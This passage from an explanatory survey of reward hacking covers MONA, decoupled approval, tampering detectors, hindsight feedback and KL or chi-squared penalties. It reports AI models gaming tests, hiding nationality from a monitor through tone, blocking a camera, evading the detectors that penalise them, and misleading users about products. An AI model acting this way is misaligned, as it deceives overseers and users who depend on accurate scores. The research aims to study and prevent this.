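They demonstrated this with two actions. The supervisor's approval is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, but taking the second adds 10 to whatever feedback the algorithm receives. The algorithm favoured the first action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, and in 15 of 100 without it. Ordinary approval Q-learning, which always gets feedback on the action it takes, did so in none of its runs.

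Pooling scores from different stages of training can mislead because the policy changes. Suppose an assistant doing one-day jobs spends half its training nudging 99% of the time and the other half nudging 1% of the time. In each half, queries about helping score 4 more on average than queries about nudging. But nearly all the queries about nudging come from the first half, when almost every user is in an inflated mood, and nearly all the queries about helping come from the second. Over all of training, queries about nudging average 6.9 and queries about helping average 6.1. An algorithm that pools the scores therefore ranks nudging above helping, even though the action and the query are independent at every step.

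The correction, known as importance sampling, weights each update in inverse proportion to the probability of its query, so rare queries count for more. In the example, the averages become 4.5 for nudging and 8.5 for helping. In the Unlock Door task, leaving out the correction raised the tampering rate from 12% to 19%. A designer who checked only that an action couldn't affect its own score would have missed this problem.

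### Leaving later rewards out of the objective

Decoupled approval requires a person to judge actions the assistant didn't take. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, presents a Google DeepMind method that keeps the feedback on the action taken and removes the assistant's reason to influence later feedback. The introduction to Filan (2025), an interview with co-author David Lindner, describes the method as optimising actions against a human's sense of whether those actions are generally good.

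The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI needs at least two steps to get the high reward. For example, an assistant might persuade a user to turn off alerts from their bank and later report savings that don't exist. Neither step looks especially suspicious by itself, and the first makes the second harder for the user to check.

At step i, MONA leaves out all later rewards and maximises only

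rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In the causal diagram, no path then leads from the action through a later state to anything the agent is maximising. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does still have an incentive to influence the approval it receives now.

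In the ratings example, MONA removes the incentive from the 45 points that a first-day nudge adds on later days. But the nudge also adds 5 points on the first day, more than the 4 it loses, so the assistant still sends it if the user gives their approval after reading the nudge. MONA would prevent a nudge that added only 1 point to each rating, because that nudge gains more than it loses only over several days.

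### What happened when researchers trained with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods received the same supervision at each step and differed only in how many steps ahead they optimized.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its programs passed these tests easily but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but did better on the held-back tests. It also came across the trick during training, but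 later reward did not reinforce it.

The second setting involved loan applications. The model first rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A model would therefore score higher if it could convey nationality in the rewrite without the monitor detecting it.

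Ordinary training produced a model that conveyed nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it described the same figures more doubtfully and used the difference in tone to decide. Swapping nationalities greatly reduced its score. The same swap made little difference to the MONA model, which scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

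The monitor may not have taught the first model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. They suspect that Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third setting was a gridworld in which an agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent could collect the reward twice by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, while agents that planned further ahead blocked the camera.

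These settings are small, and the first two last only two steps. Because the researchers designed each one so that cheating would take several steps, the results don't show how much of the cheating in ordinary training takes several steps. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the chatbots that learned to manipulate simulated users did so within one or two exchanges, so MONA would probably not have stopped most of that manipulation.

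### Where the forecast comes from

The overseer has to judge whether an action seems good without seeing how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval depends on the outcome instead, by replacing the forecast in the loan task. After the model rewrote an application, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision became the approval for the rewrite. The frozen copy couldn't learn to cooperate, but it was already sensitive to tone. The hacking returned, because the model in training learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of the rewrite.

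This rules out some attractive ways to improve a forecast. A person who completes the task from where the assistant left off and reports how well it went may unknowingly finish the assistant's trick. A prediction market could also fail, because traders might spot the hidden signal in a loan summary, correctly predict that it will lead to a high reward, and bid up its approval.

When the reward depends on an overseer's forecast, the assistant can learn only what the overseer can recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo program played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant. A system trained on experts' approval would be unlikely to learn that move. In Go, where winning is a perfect measure of success, the system loses something by missing such moves. When the measure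 is a user's satisfaction, an equally baffling action could serve the user very well or just be a clever way to raise the rating, and the overseer has no good way to tell which.

Rewarding approved actions doesn't limit an assistant to its overseer's level of performance. Suppose the approval for each action is a forecast of the reward an expert would earn by taking over afterwards, and the assistant picks the action with the highest forecast at each step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this assistant earns at least as much as the expert on average. If the forecasts instead assume optimal decisions after each action, the assistant does as well as any policy could.

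Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still find and fix reward hacking before it did serious harm. That reasoning looks weaker since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The researchers do recommend using MONA earlier where even rare, disguised failures are unacceptable. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the misbehavior that survives is whatever the monitor can't catch.

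### Scoring the steps of an answer

Process-based feedback scores each step, while outcome-based feedback scores only the result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) compared the two by training language models to solve school mathematics problems. A model trained to imitate people's written solutions gave the wrong final answer 22.3% of the time, and one trained only on whether its answers were right did so 23.5% of the time.

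The two models differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's contained a reasoning mistake. In one of the second model's solutions, a man "goes out 6 face masks every day", but the total is correct. These figures are rough because the human judges often disagreed about what counted as a mistake.

A wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also tends to reward good steps. This helps explain why a reward model trained only on final answers was fairly good at recognising correct steps. The researchers expect feedback on outcomes and feedback on steps to diverge more in other areas. For example, a user can be very satisfied with an outcome that the assistant reached by manipulating them.

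In principle, scoring each action separately removes the reward for changing a user's preferences, because the change affects only the scores of later actions, but this works only if training doesn't pass those scores back to the earlier action. In the MONA experiments, the models that learned to cheat were scored on every step, but ordinary training added the scores together. A step that looked acceptable and made the next one easier to fake therefore earned a higher total. Knowing that an assistant learns from process-based feedback is thus not enough to tell whether it can gain from influencing the user.

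### When a flattered user approves of flattery

The proof for decoupled approval assumes that when an action influences the person giving approval, it raises their scores for all actions equally. This is plausible if the action puts them in a good mood, but less so if it flatters them, since someone who has just enjoyed a compliment may become keener on compliments in particular. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings. They call actions like flattery self-aggrandising, because they raise the score a person gives when asked about those same actions.

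Suppose a nudged user adds 5 to a query about helping but 12 to a query about nudging. With one-day jobs and a new user each day, the last factor in the expected update becomes

(2 + 12p) − (6 + 5p) = 7p − 4

This is negative as long as the assistant nudges less than four-sevenths of the time, or about 57%. An assistant learns to help if it starts below that level and to nudge more and more if it starts above it. Uesato and colleagues suspect more generally that decoupled approval stays safe if self-aggrandising actions are rare enough. If so, an assistant that rarely takes such actions at the start of training would have some protection even when the assumption is false.

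That protection depends on the assistant getting a new user each day. If it keeps the same user for ten days and the change is permanent, then after a single nudge, queries about nudging score 14 and queries about helping score 11, whatever the assistant does. Every expected update from then on favours nudging. A personal assistant is much closer to this case, and it may send the first nudge by accident.

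A limited rating scale also breaks the assumption, though less seriously. If scores stop at 10, a nudged user gives 10 to helping and 7 to nudging, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 3. If the user's mood is so good that they give 10 to everything, the assistant learns nothing from their ratings, but it isn't pushed towards nudging.

### What a supervisor can judge

Both methods assume that the supervisor's approval is accurate. A user might see nothing wrong with a game recommendation and approve one every evening until they have become dependent on games. Uesato and colleagues similarly note in the 2022 paper that innocuous-looking decisions can have large effects in aggregate. Myopic training wouldn't favour the recommendations for creating dependence, but it wouldn't discourage them either if nobody foresaw the dependence.

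Farquhar and colleagues measured the effect of poor foresight in the gridworld by adding random noise to the forecasts. With very noisy forecasts, the fully myopic agent more often failed to push the box in. Letting the agent plan a few steps ahead restored its performance without leading it to block the camera, but when it planned further ahead, it cheated again. In that small world, the researchers could try every setting and see which ones were safe. A developer of a personal assistant would have to choose the planning horizon without being able to see all the cheating.

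Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacking but doesn't guarantee that none will occur. A myopic agent could still carry out a long-term hack by chance, because its first step looks good for other reasons. Their paper gives a decision problem with the same kind of luck, in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the best possible total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

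The supervisor also has to judge an action by what this particular assistant will do next. An expert traveller might approve of a cheap itinerary with two separate tickets because they know how to rebook if the first train is late. If the assistant can't rebook, the supervisor should rate a safer ticket higher. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that approval should ideally change as the assistant improves, and that people may find this an unnatural way to give feedback.

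Choosing the size of a step is similarly difficult. People can judge "book the 9:15 train" much more easily than a cursor movement, so larger steps allow better approval. But MONA offers no protection within a step, and a large step such as "persuade the user to accept the later train" can contain a whole manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the largest step that the overseer can still evaluate accurately. They argue that hacking within a single step is usually easier to detect than a plan spread over many steps.

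An assistant could explain why each action is a good idea before the overseer scores it. This might make up for some of the overseer's lack of foresight, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it can also make single-step hacking more likely, since the explanation gives the assistant another chance to persuade the overseer.

### How long-run influence can return through an outer loop

Developers usually train several versions of a system, compare them and keep the best, and this outer loop may optimise over a much longer time horizon than the training inside it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied whether the outer loop could bring back incentives that myopic training had removed. They call an incentive hidden if acting on it would improve performance but the learning algorithm doesn't learn to do so.

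One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward now and raises it in the next round, so a myopic agent should always defect. Defecting passes the test, because cooperation stands for any investment in influencing the future. In a second test, a system predicts two quantities, and deliberately mispredicting one makes the other easier to predict later.

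Ordinary learning algorithms generally passed these tests, but Q-learning sometimes failed even though it was supposed to be myopic. Failures became common when the researchers added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that has given up immediate reward for more reward later scores higher by the time of the comparison, so its copies spread. In a simulated news recommender, the same method produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests.

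The weaker nudge from the ratings example, which adds only 1 to each later rating, shows how this could happen with an assistant. Myopic training favours helping, which earns 6, over nudging, which earns 3. Suppose a company gives two versions of the assistant to different users for ten days and keeps the one with the higher total. A version that always helps gets 60. A version that nudges on the first day, perhaps by accident, and then helps gets 66 (3 + 9 × 7). The company keeps the second version, although no step of training favoured nudging over helping.

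Decoupled approval has the same weakness. The corruption cancels when training compares two queries under one policy, but not when a developer compares two policies by their average scores. In the one-day example with the original nudge, an assistant that nudges with probability p has an average true score of 6 − 4p on its queries. Corruption adds 5p, so its average observed score is 6 + p. Decoupled training lowers p, which raises the true score but lowers the observed one, so a developer who keeps the version with the highest observed score will undo the improvement.

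Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the learners through different copies of the environment, so that no learner stays in one copy long enough to benefit from changing it. In the ten-day example, each version of the assistant would serve a different user every day, and most of the benefit of a nudge would go to the version that served that user next. This worked in both simple tests but not in the news recommender. It would also be hard to apply to a personal assistant, which is useful partly because it stays with one person and remembers them.

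## Can the feedback itself be made harder to manipulate?

Training on approval changes what an assistant learns from a score. Developers can also try to protect the score itself by moving the scorer out of the assistant's reach, watching for tampering, asking for the rating later or replacing the rater. They can also limit how far the assistant may change its behaviour to get a higher score.

### Keeping the scorer out of reach

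The simplest protection for an automated test is to run it where the agent can't change it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping the checking code read-only and letting the agent write only to its solution files. The paper's own experiment shows how easy it is to misjudge which files to protect. In it, an agent has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. One file holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and a second file holds the test.

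Two of the models they trained learned to cheat in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test almost every time it cheated. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct changed the target to a number its expression could reach, and never touched the test. Locking the test file would have stopped the first model but not the second, because the target was in a file the agent was supposed to edit.

Making tests read-only also doesn't hide what they check. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) recorded 173,561 attempts at programming-contest problems by a small model, Qwen3-8B, which could edit the tests in some attempts but not in others. The prompts told it to pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only version added that printing the expected outputs would count as success. The model took shortcuts in about a fifth of the read-only attempts, slightly more often than when it could edit the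 tests. After each failure, it saw the input and expected output of a failing case, which is all it needed to hard-code the answer.

When the researchers removed the invitation to cheat, the agent took shortcuts in only about 1% of attempts with read-only tests. They give no matching figure for editable tests, so we can't tell how much making the tests read-only helped. A developer could keep all the expected outputs secret, but the agent would have less information for fixing honest mistakes.

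A user can't be isolated from an assistant that has to talk to them, but a company could have the work rated by someone who has never dealt with the assistant. In the ratings example, even after the user's own ratings had gone up by 5, this person would still give 6 for helping and 2 for a nudge, so nudging would lose 4 points. But an outside rater knows less about what the user wanted and still has to read what the assistant wrote. Wen and colleagues found that an assistant's writing can mislead even people paid to judge it correctly.

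### Looking for signs of tampering

A developer who can't prevent tampering might still be able to detect it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases in which an AI falsifies several measurements at once so that a bad outcome looks good. In one of the stories generated for the paper, an AI has two months to earn $5 billion and decides to forge the company's bank website instead.

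Their set-up divides cases into two groups. In trusted cases, people understand what the AI did and know that the measurements are right. In untrusted cases, the measurements may all be positive, but people can't tell whether the AI succeeded or tampered with them. The detector has to distinguish success from tampering without seeing any correct answers for the untrusted group. For a personal assistant, the trusted cases might be simple bookings that the user checked by hand.

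One of their methods uses disagreement between measurements to train a detector. If a phone call to the bank and the bank's website give different balances, something like tampering has probably happened. The detector learns what such cases look like in a language model's internal activity, then looks for the same signs where the measurements agree. It beat simple methods on three of the four datasets, but did worse than them on the fourth, which contained incorrect programs that passed their tests. No method matched a detector trained on the correct answers. The researchers built the examples of tampering themselves rather than training an AI to tamper.

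Results since then have been mixed. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used detectors to flag cases where the model's internal activity differed from its activity on the training cases. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They think such methods may be good enough when little is at stake.

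Jiang and colleagues got much better results on a narrower problem for which they had labelled examples. Their detector combines simple features of the finished files with the internal activity that the model already produces while writing code. It ranks a shortcut as more suspicious than an honest attempt at the same problem 99.7% of the time on average.

The detectors' accuracy depended heavily on how their training data was labelled. An agent might delete one test and still fail because of another. If the labels mark only successful cheats, this attempt counts as honest. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained on such labels ranked shortcuts above other attempts only 13% to 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained to recognise any attempt to cheat, successful or not, did so at least 96% of the time.

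### Punishing what the detector finds

Jiang and colleagues then used their detector as a penalty during reinforcement learning. The agent's reward was

R − λψ

where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

| Penalty (λ) | Passing solutions that cheated | Attempts that passed honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82–91% | 5–8% |
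| 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 2 or 10 | 1–5% | 27–32% |

The smallest penalty (λ = 0.5) had almost no effect. At that setting, a cheat that the detector flags with full confidence still earns a reward of 0.5, while an honest failure earns 0. The agent failed most of these problems when it worked honestly, so cheating earned more reward.

Khalifa and colleagues found that small penalties can work when the task is easier. Detected cheats still earned a reward of 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, but cheating fell below 20% in all three settings while honest performance kept improving. In the best condition, the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, so honest work could earn more than even the most lightly punished cheat. This probably explains the difference between the two studies.

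In that best condition, the researchers used no penalty. They first trained their models on examples written by a stronger model, and about 1.2% of those examples contained cheating. After reinforcement learning, the most susceptible model cheated in 96% of tasks. When they removed the cheating examples beforehand, cheating stayed close to zero throughout. This filtering requires someone to check the correct answers only once, on a fixed set of examples.

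A penalty also doesn't fix a weak test. Even with large penalties, only 16% to 17% of attempts in Jiang and colleagues' study were honest and passed a set of hidden tests. Nearly half of the programs that passed honestly therefore didn't fully work.

More seriously, a penalty affects only the cheats that the detector notices. Suppose honest work passes 30% of the time, λ is 10, and the detector catches a given cheat with probability d. The cheat then earns 1 − 10d on average, which is more than the 0.3 from honest work if d is below 7%. Training therefore encourages cheats that are caught less often than this and discourages the rest. As with the nudge, the agent doesn't have to intend any of this.

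Jiang and colleagues saw this happen with a simple detector based on the words in the agent's code. At first, it ranked cheats above honest solutions 96% of the time. After 240 training steps with this detector as the penalty, that figure was 14%, and 46% of passing solutions were cheats again. The detector scored 339 of 344 cheats below one half, so a developer watching its scores would have thought that cheating had almost disappeared. A second detector, which used internal activity and was not part of this training, still flagged 96% of these cheats. This is a good argument for keeping at least one detector out of training.

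Larger models have also learned to evade the detectors they were trained against, as the simulated apple-gathering agent did. Khalifa and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which a model first cheated openly. After further training, its written reasoning concealed its intentions, but it still cheated at a high rate.

The detector based on internal activity kept working when Jiang and colleagues used it as a penalty. With λ at 10, the share of cheats was still only 0.8% in longer runs. But they trained one small model for at most 360 steps, and nobody deliberately tried to defeat the detector. Earlier work they cite found that reinforcement learning can give a model an incentive to evade this kind of monitor too.

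The first problem for an assistant that talks to people is detecting manipulation reliably. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles, every cheat requires changing a file, so a program can find it by comparing the files before and after. There is no comparable check for changes to a user's mood or expectations. The closest equivalent is a model that reads conversations and looks for manipulation. When Williams and colleagues used such a model as a filter in their booking task, the chatbot switched to a kind of manipulation that the filter often missed.

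### Asking after the consequences are known

A shopper who has just heard that a television has 8K resolution may be very satisfied with the assistant, and much less so when the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that someone who rates advice immediately is really forecasting how well it will turn out, using information that the assistant supplied. They compare two ways of valuing a conversation:

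foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, and U(s) is how well the user's decision would turn out in that state. b(s) is the probability the user assigns to s after the conversation, while P(s) is the probability given by a model of the world that doesn't depend on what the assistant said.

Suppose buying the television is worth 1 if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't, and the real chance that it does is 10%. If the assistant convinces the shopper that the chance is 90%, the foresight value of the purchase is 0.8 and its hindsight value is −0.8. The assistant can raise the foresight value by changing what the shopper believes, but it can raise the hindsight value only by helping the shopper make a better decision.

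It would be slow to wait for real consequences, and some of them would harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulate them:

1. A simulated customer asks the assistant about three products. The assistant can see a table of their features and prices, but the customer can't see the features.
2. The customer buys one of the products or none.
3. A language model tells the customer how the purchase turned out, for example that the television lacks the resolution they needed.
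4. The customer compares two such experiences and chooses the better one. Training uses about 10,000 of these choices.

Real usefulness was scored separately from satisfaction: −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. An assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to claim features that the products didn't have, and satisfaction rose while usefulness fell below zero. When the ratings were given with hindsight, satisfaction and usefulness rose together.

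The researchers then tested two trained assistants on 200 people, who received a shopping requirement and chose from a list of products.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, based on buyers' decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

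A company that looked only at the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants. Those ratings did not correlate significantly with usefulness for the assistant trained on them.

The purchases were imaginary, the chatbot's replies were written in advance, and each outcome depended on a fact that was easy to check. Advice about a career or a relationship may never have such a clear result, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations. People who bought nothing received no further information, so they would never have found out if the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase, the way the booking chatbot learned to discourage trips.

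Hindsight also does little to counter the nudge in the ratings example. A nudged user would still add 5 points after seeing how each booking turned out. If the assistant had lowered their expectations, they would compare the real outcome with those lower expectations.

Hindsight feedback also conflicts with MONA because it deliberately makes ratings depend on outcomes. In MONA's loan experiment, cheating returned when approval depended on outcomes. Liang and colleagues limit this danger by simulating the outcome with a model that doesn't have to see the conversation. A developer who collected real ratings a month later would lose this protection, because the assistant could spend that month influencing how the outcome looked.

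### Grading by a written standard

A developer can also write down what a good answer is and have a language model grade answers against this standard. Anthropic publishes a standard for its assistant called a constitution, and OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec. Liang and colleagues describe constitutional AI, an early method from Anthropic in which a language model criticises and refines answers, and developers use the resulting data to train a fixed reward model.

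Such a grader has one clear advantage over a user if it starts afresh with each conversation, because flattery on Monday can't raise its ratings on Tuesday. In the ratings example, this removes the 45 points that a first-day nudge gains on later days. The 5 points gained on the first day remain if the grader rates the message favourably. A written rule against lowering people's expectations helps only if the grader can detect when a message does this. Unlike users, all copies of the grader also share the same weaknesses, so a message that misleads it once will probably work in every conversation.

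A grader can seem more reliable than it is. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that write a critique of two answers and then choose between them. Developers usually train these models only on whether they choose correctly. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of one smaller model's. Some of these critiques were wrong, and others raised a minor point but missed the main fault.

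In mathematics, the same models very rarely reached a right answer by bad reasoning. A choice between two answers is different because guessing is right half the time. For example, a grader that prefers the honest answer because it is longer will look accurate in tests, but an assistant trained on its verdicts would learn to write longer answers, much as Hahm and colleagues' model learned to mention "AI".

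Wang and colleagues improved their graders by also rewarding critiques that made the same main points as a person's critique, so the method required human input. On only 49 examples, a language model identified sound critiques with 92% accuracy when it could compare them with a human one. Without that comparison, the same model's accuracy was 73%, and two cheaper models scored 49% and 27%. Adding a second AI to check the first is therefore a weak safeguard by itself.

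Even the comparison with human critiques can be gamed. Wang and colleagues avoided scoring a grader by how many of the human critique's points it covered, because this tended to cause reward hacking. A grader can presumably cover more points by raising as many objections as possible. The researchers also had to keep retraining the model that predicted the grader's scores, because it became less accurate as the grader's critiques changed.

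A better grader makes exploitation harder but doesn't rule it out. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used a large reward model to represent the true reward for a chatbot's answers, and a smaller one as the flawed proxy that training would exploit. In their other experiments, they also trained an agent directly on the true reward, as an upper limit. They left this out for the chatbot because they found that, with enough optimisation, the chatbot could exploit the large reward model too.

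### Staying close to a trusted policy

The last measure accepts that the score will have flaws and limits how hard the assistant can push on them. Developers already do this in most reinforcement learning from human feedback. They start from a policy they trust, usually the model before this stage of training, and penalise the new policy for differing from it. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) gives the standard objective as the average of

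r(y | x) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

over requests x and the new policy's answers y. Here r is the reward model's score, π is the new policy, π₀ is the trusted one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Suppose an assistant does one-day jobs, and the trusted policy nudges 1% of the time. Nudging earns a rating of 7 and helping earns 6. The best policy under this objective multiplies the odds of nudging by e^(1/β), so the assistant nudges 2.7% of the time if β is 1 and 60% of the time if β is 0.2. The penalty only restrains the assistant, and it restrains improvements in the same way. If the trusted policy never nudges, the new one won't either, whatever β is.

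Laidlaw and colleagues worked out when such a penalty protects the true reward. They observe that designers choose a score because it correlates with what they want under ordinary behaviour. They call a score a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that occur under the trusted policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed correlates with short journeys when people drive normally. Self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the slip roads, which kept the motorway fast but left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely.

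They prove that, for any policy π that does only things the trusted policy sometimes does,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the trusted policy, each divided by the standard deviation of its reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average, under the new policy, of

μ(s, a) / μ₀(s, a) − 1

where μ and μ₀ say how often the new and the trusted policy take action a in state s. If the right-hand side of the inequality is above zero, the new policy is better by the true reward, even though nobody has observed that reward. Maximising it amounts to maximising the proxy minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation.

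To show how this works, the ratings example must also let the user's ratings vary with the quality of the help. Suppose the trusted assistant helps well half the time (worth 6, rated 6), helps poorly 49% of the time (worth 2, rated 2) and nudges 1% of the time (worth 2, rated 7). The correlation between ratings and true reward is then 0.97, but an assistant that maximises ratings always nudges, which lowers the true average from 4 to 2. The formula gives a λ of about 0.49. Always helping well has a χ² of 1 and scores 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. Always nudging has a χ² of 99 and scores 7 − 4.9 = 2.1, which is less than the trusted assistant's 4.05.

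The √χ² penalty rises much faster than the usual KL penalty for behaviour that is rare under the trusted policy. If the trusted policy nudged once in 10,000 days instead of once in 100, the KL divergence of a policy that always nudges would double from 4.6 to 9.2, while its √χ² would go from about 10 to 100.

Second, it compares the situations that the two policies bring about as well as their actions. A single nudge on the first day barely changes the assistant's actions, but the assistant then spends nine more days with a user who has been nudged, a situation that rarely arises under the trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties based only on actions can almost never guarantee an improvement in true reward. When a chatbot gives only one answer, the two comparisons are the same, so the difference matters mainly for longer conversations and tasks.

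They tested the penalties in five settings. Each figure is the median true reward over five runs at that method's best penalty strength, and higher is better.

| Setting | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
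| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The agent did worse than the trusted policy in every setting without a penalty and better in every setting with the χ² penalty, though in the pandemic simulation it achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. For the chatbot, the χ² penalty was only slightly better than the KL penalty that developers already use.

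Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined the limits of these guarantees in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They found that whether the KL penalty works depends on how the reward model's largest errors are distributed. If very large errors are extremely rare (a light-tailed distribution), relaxing the penalty lets the best policy become arbitrarily useful. If they are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), a policy can earn an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the original model, by giving slightly more probability to answers with enormous errors. This hardly changes the KL divergence. The reward models tested in the paper seemed to have light-tailed errors, but the paper warns that future sources of reward may not. A ten-point rating form can't produce heavy-tailed errors, because no single rating can be wrong by more than the length of the scale.

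Another approach builds the caution into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model fine-tuned not to overrate unfamiliar answers, and reports that training against it needed no KL penalty. With an ordinary reward model, leaving out the penalty made the results much worse.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the agent against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. The resulting objective again combines the proxy with a penalty based on χ². Their agents did better in the worst case than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and remained competitive on the true reward.

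Liu and colleagues also found a practical weakness in the earlier method, which estimates χ² with a neural network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. This network had received too little training, so agents still entered situations that the trusted policy never reached, where the proof offers no protection. Training the network for longer made this less frequent, but they suspected that the network could still be missing rare events in two of the settings.

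For a personal assistant, that network would have to detect that a user has been nudged, which may leave little trace in the messages it can compare. The developer also has to choose a value for the correlation without seeing the true reward. Liu and colleagues criticise the earlier method because it uses the true reward to choose the best setting, and nobody has the true reward in practice. They chose their own setting by worst-case performance, but say there is still no principled way to choose it.

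The trusted policy must also be trustworthy. If it already flatters users in a third of its conversations, a policy that flatters them in every conversation does so only three times as often, so the penalty is small.

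## Which preferences should count if the assistant changes them?

So far, the nudge in the ratings example has changed what the user reports but not what the user wants. A day of help was still worth 6 to them, and the extra 5 points were corruption. But a nudge might also change the user's tastes. Suppose a flattered user really gets more out of every later day, so that a day of help is now worth 11 to them. Their ratings are then accurate, and removing corruption is no longer enough to determine what the assistant should do.

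Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although the outcome would have horrified her at the start.

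### A model in which tastes can change

Carroll and colleagues extend the ordinary MDP to a dynamic-reward MDP. It has states S and actions A as before, plus a set Θ of cognitive states that the user can be in. A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how the user evaluates an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the transition function gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together:

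T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Two versions of the user can therefore score the same event differently, and each can score events that happen to the other. In the ratings example, the original user gives help a 6 and a nudge a 2, while the nudged user gives them an 11 and a 7.

A modeller could instead treat the user's tastes as part of the state and keep a single reward function, but would still have to decide which tastes that function uses to score outcomes. A modeller who uses the tastes the user has at each moment has chosen one option without discussing the others. Carroll and colleagues prove that once somebody has made this choice, the model reduces to an ordinary MDP. The modeller can then use standard methods to look for the best policy, but not to decide which tastes should count.

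In the model, a policy influences the user if their tastes develop differently than they would under an inaction policy, where the assistant does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the user.

### Eight answers

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What influence it permits or forbids |
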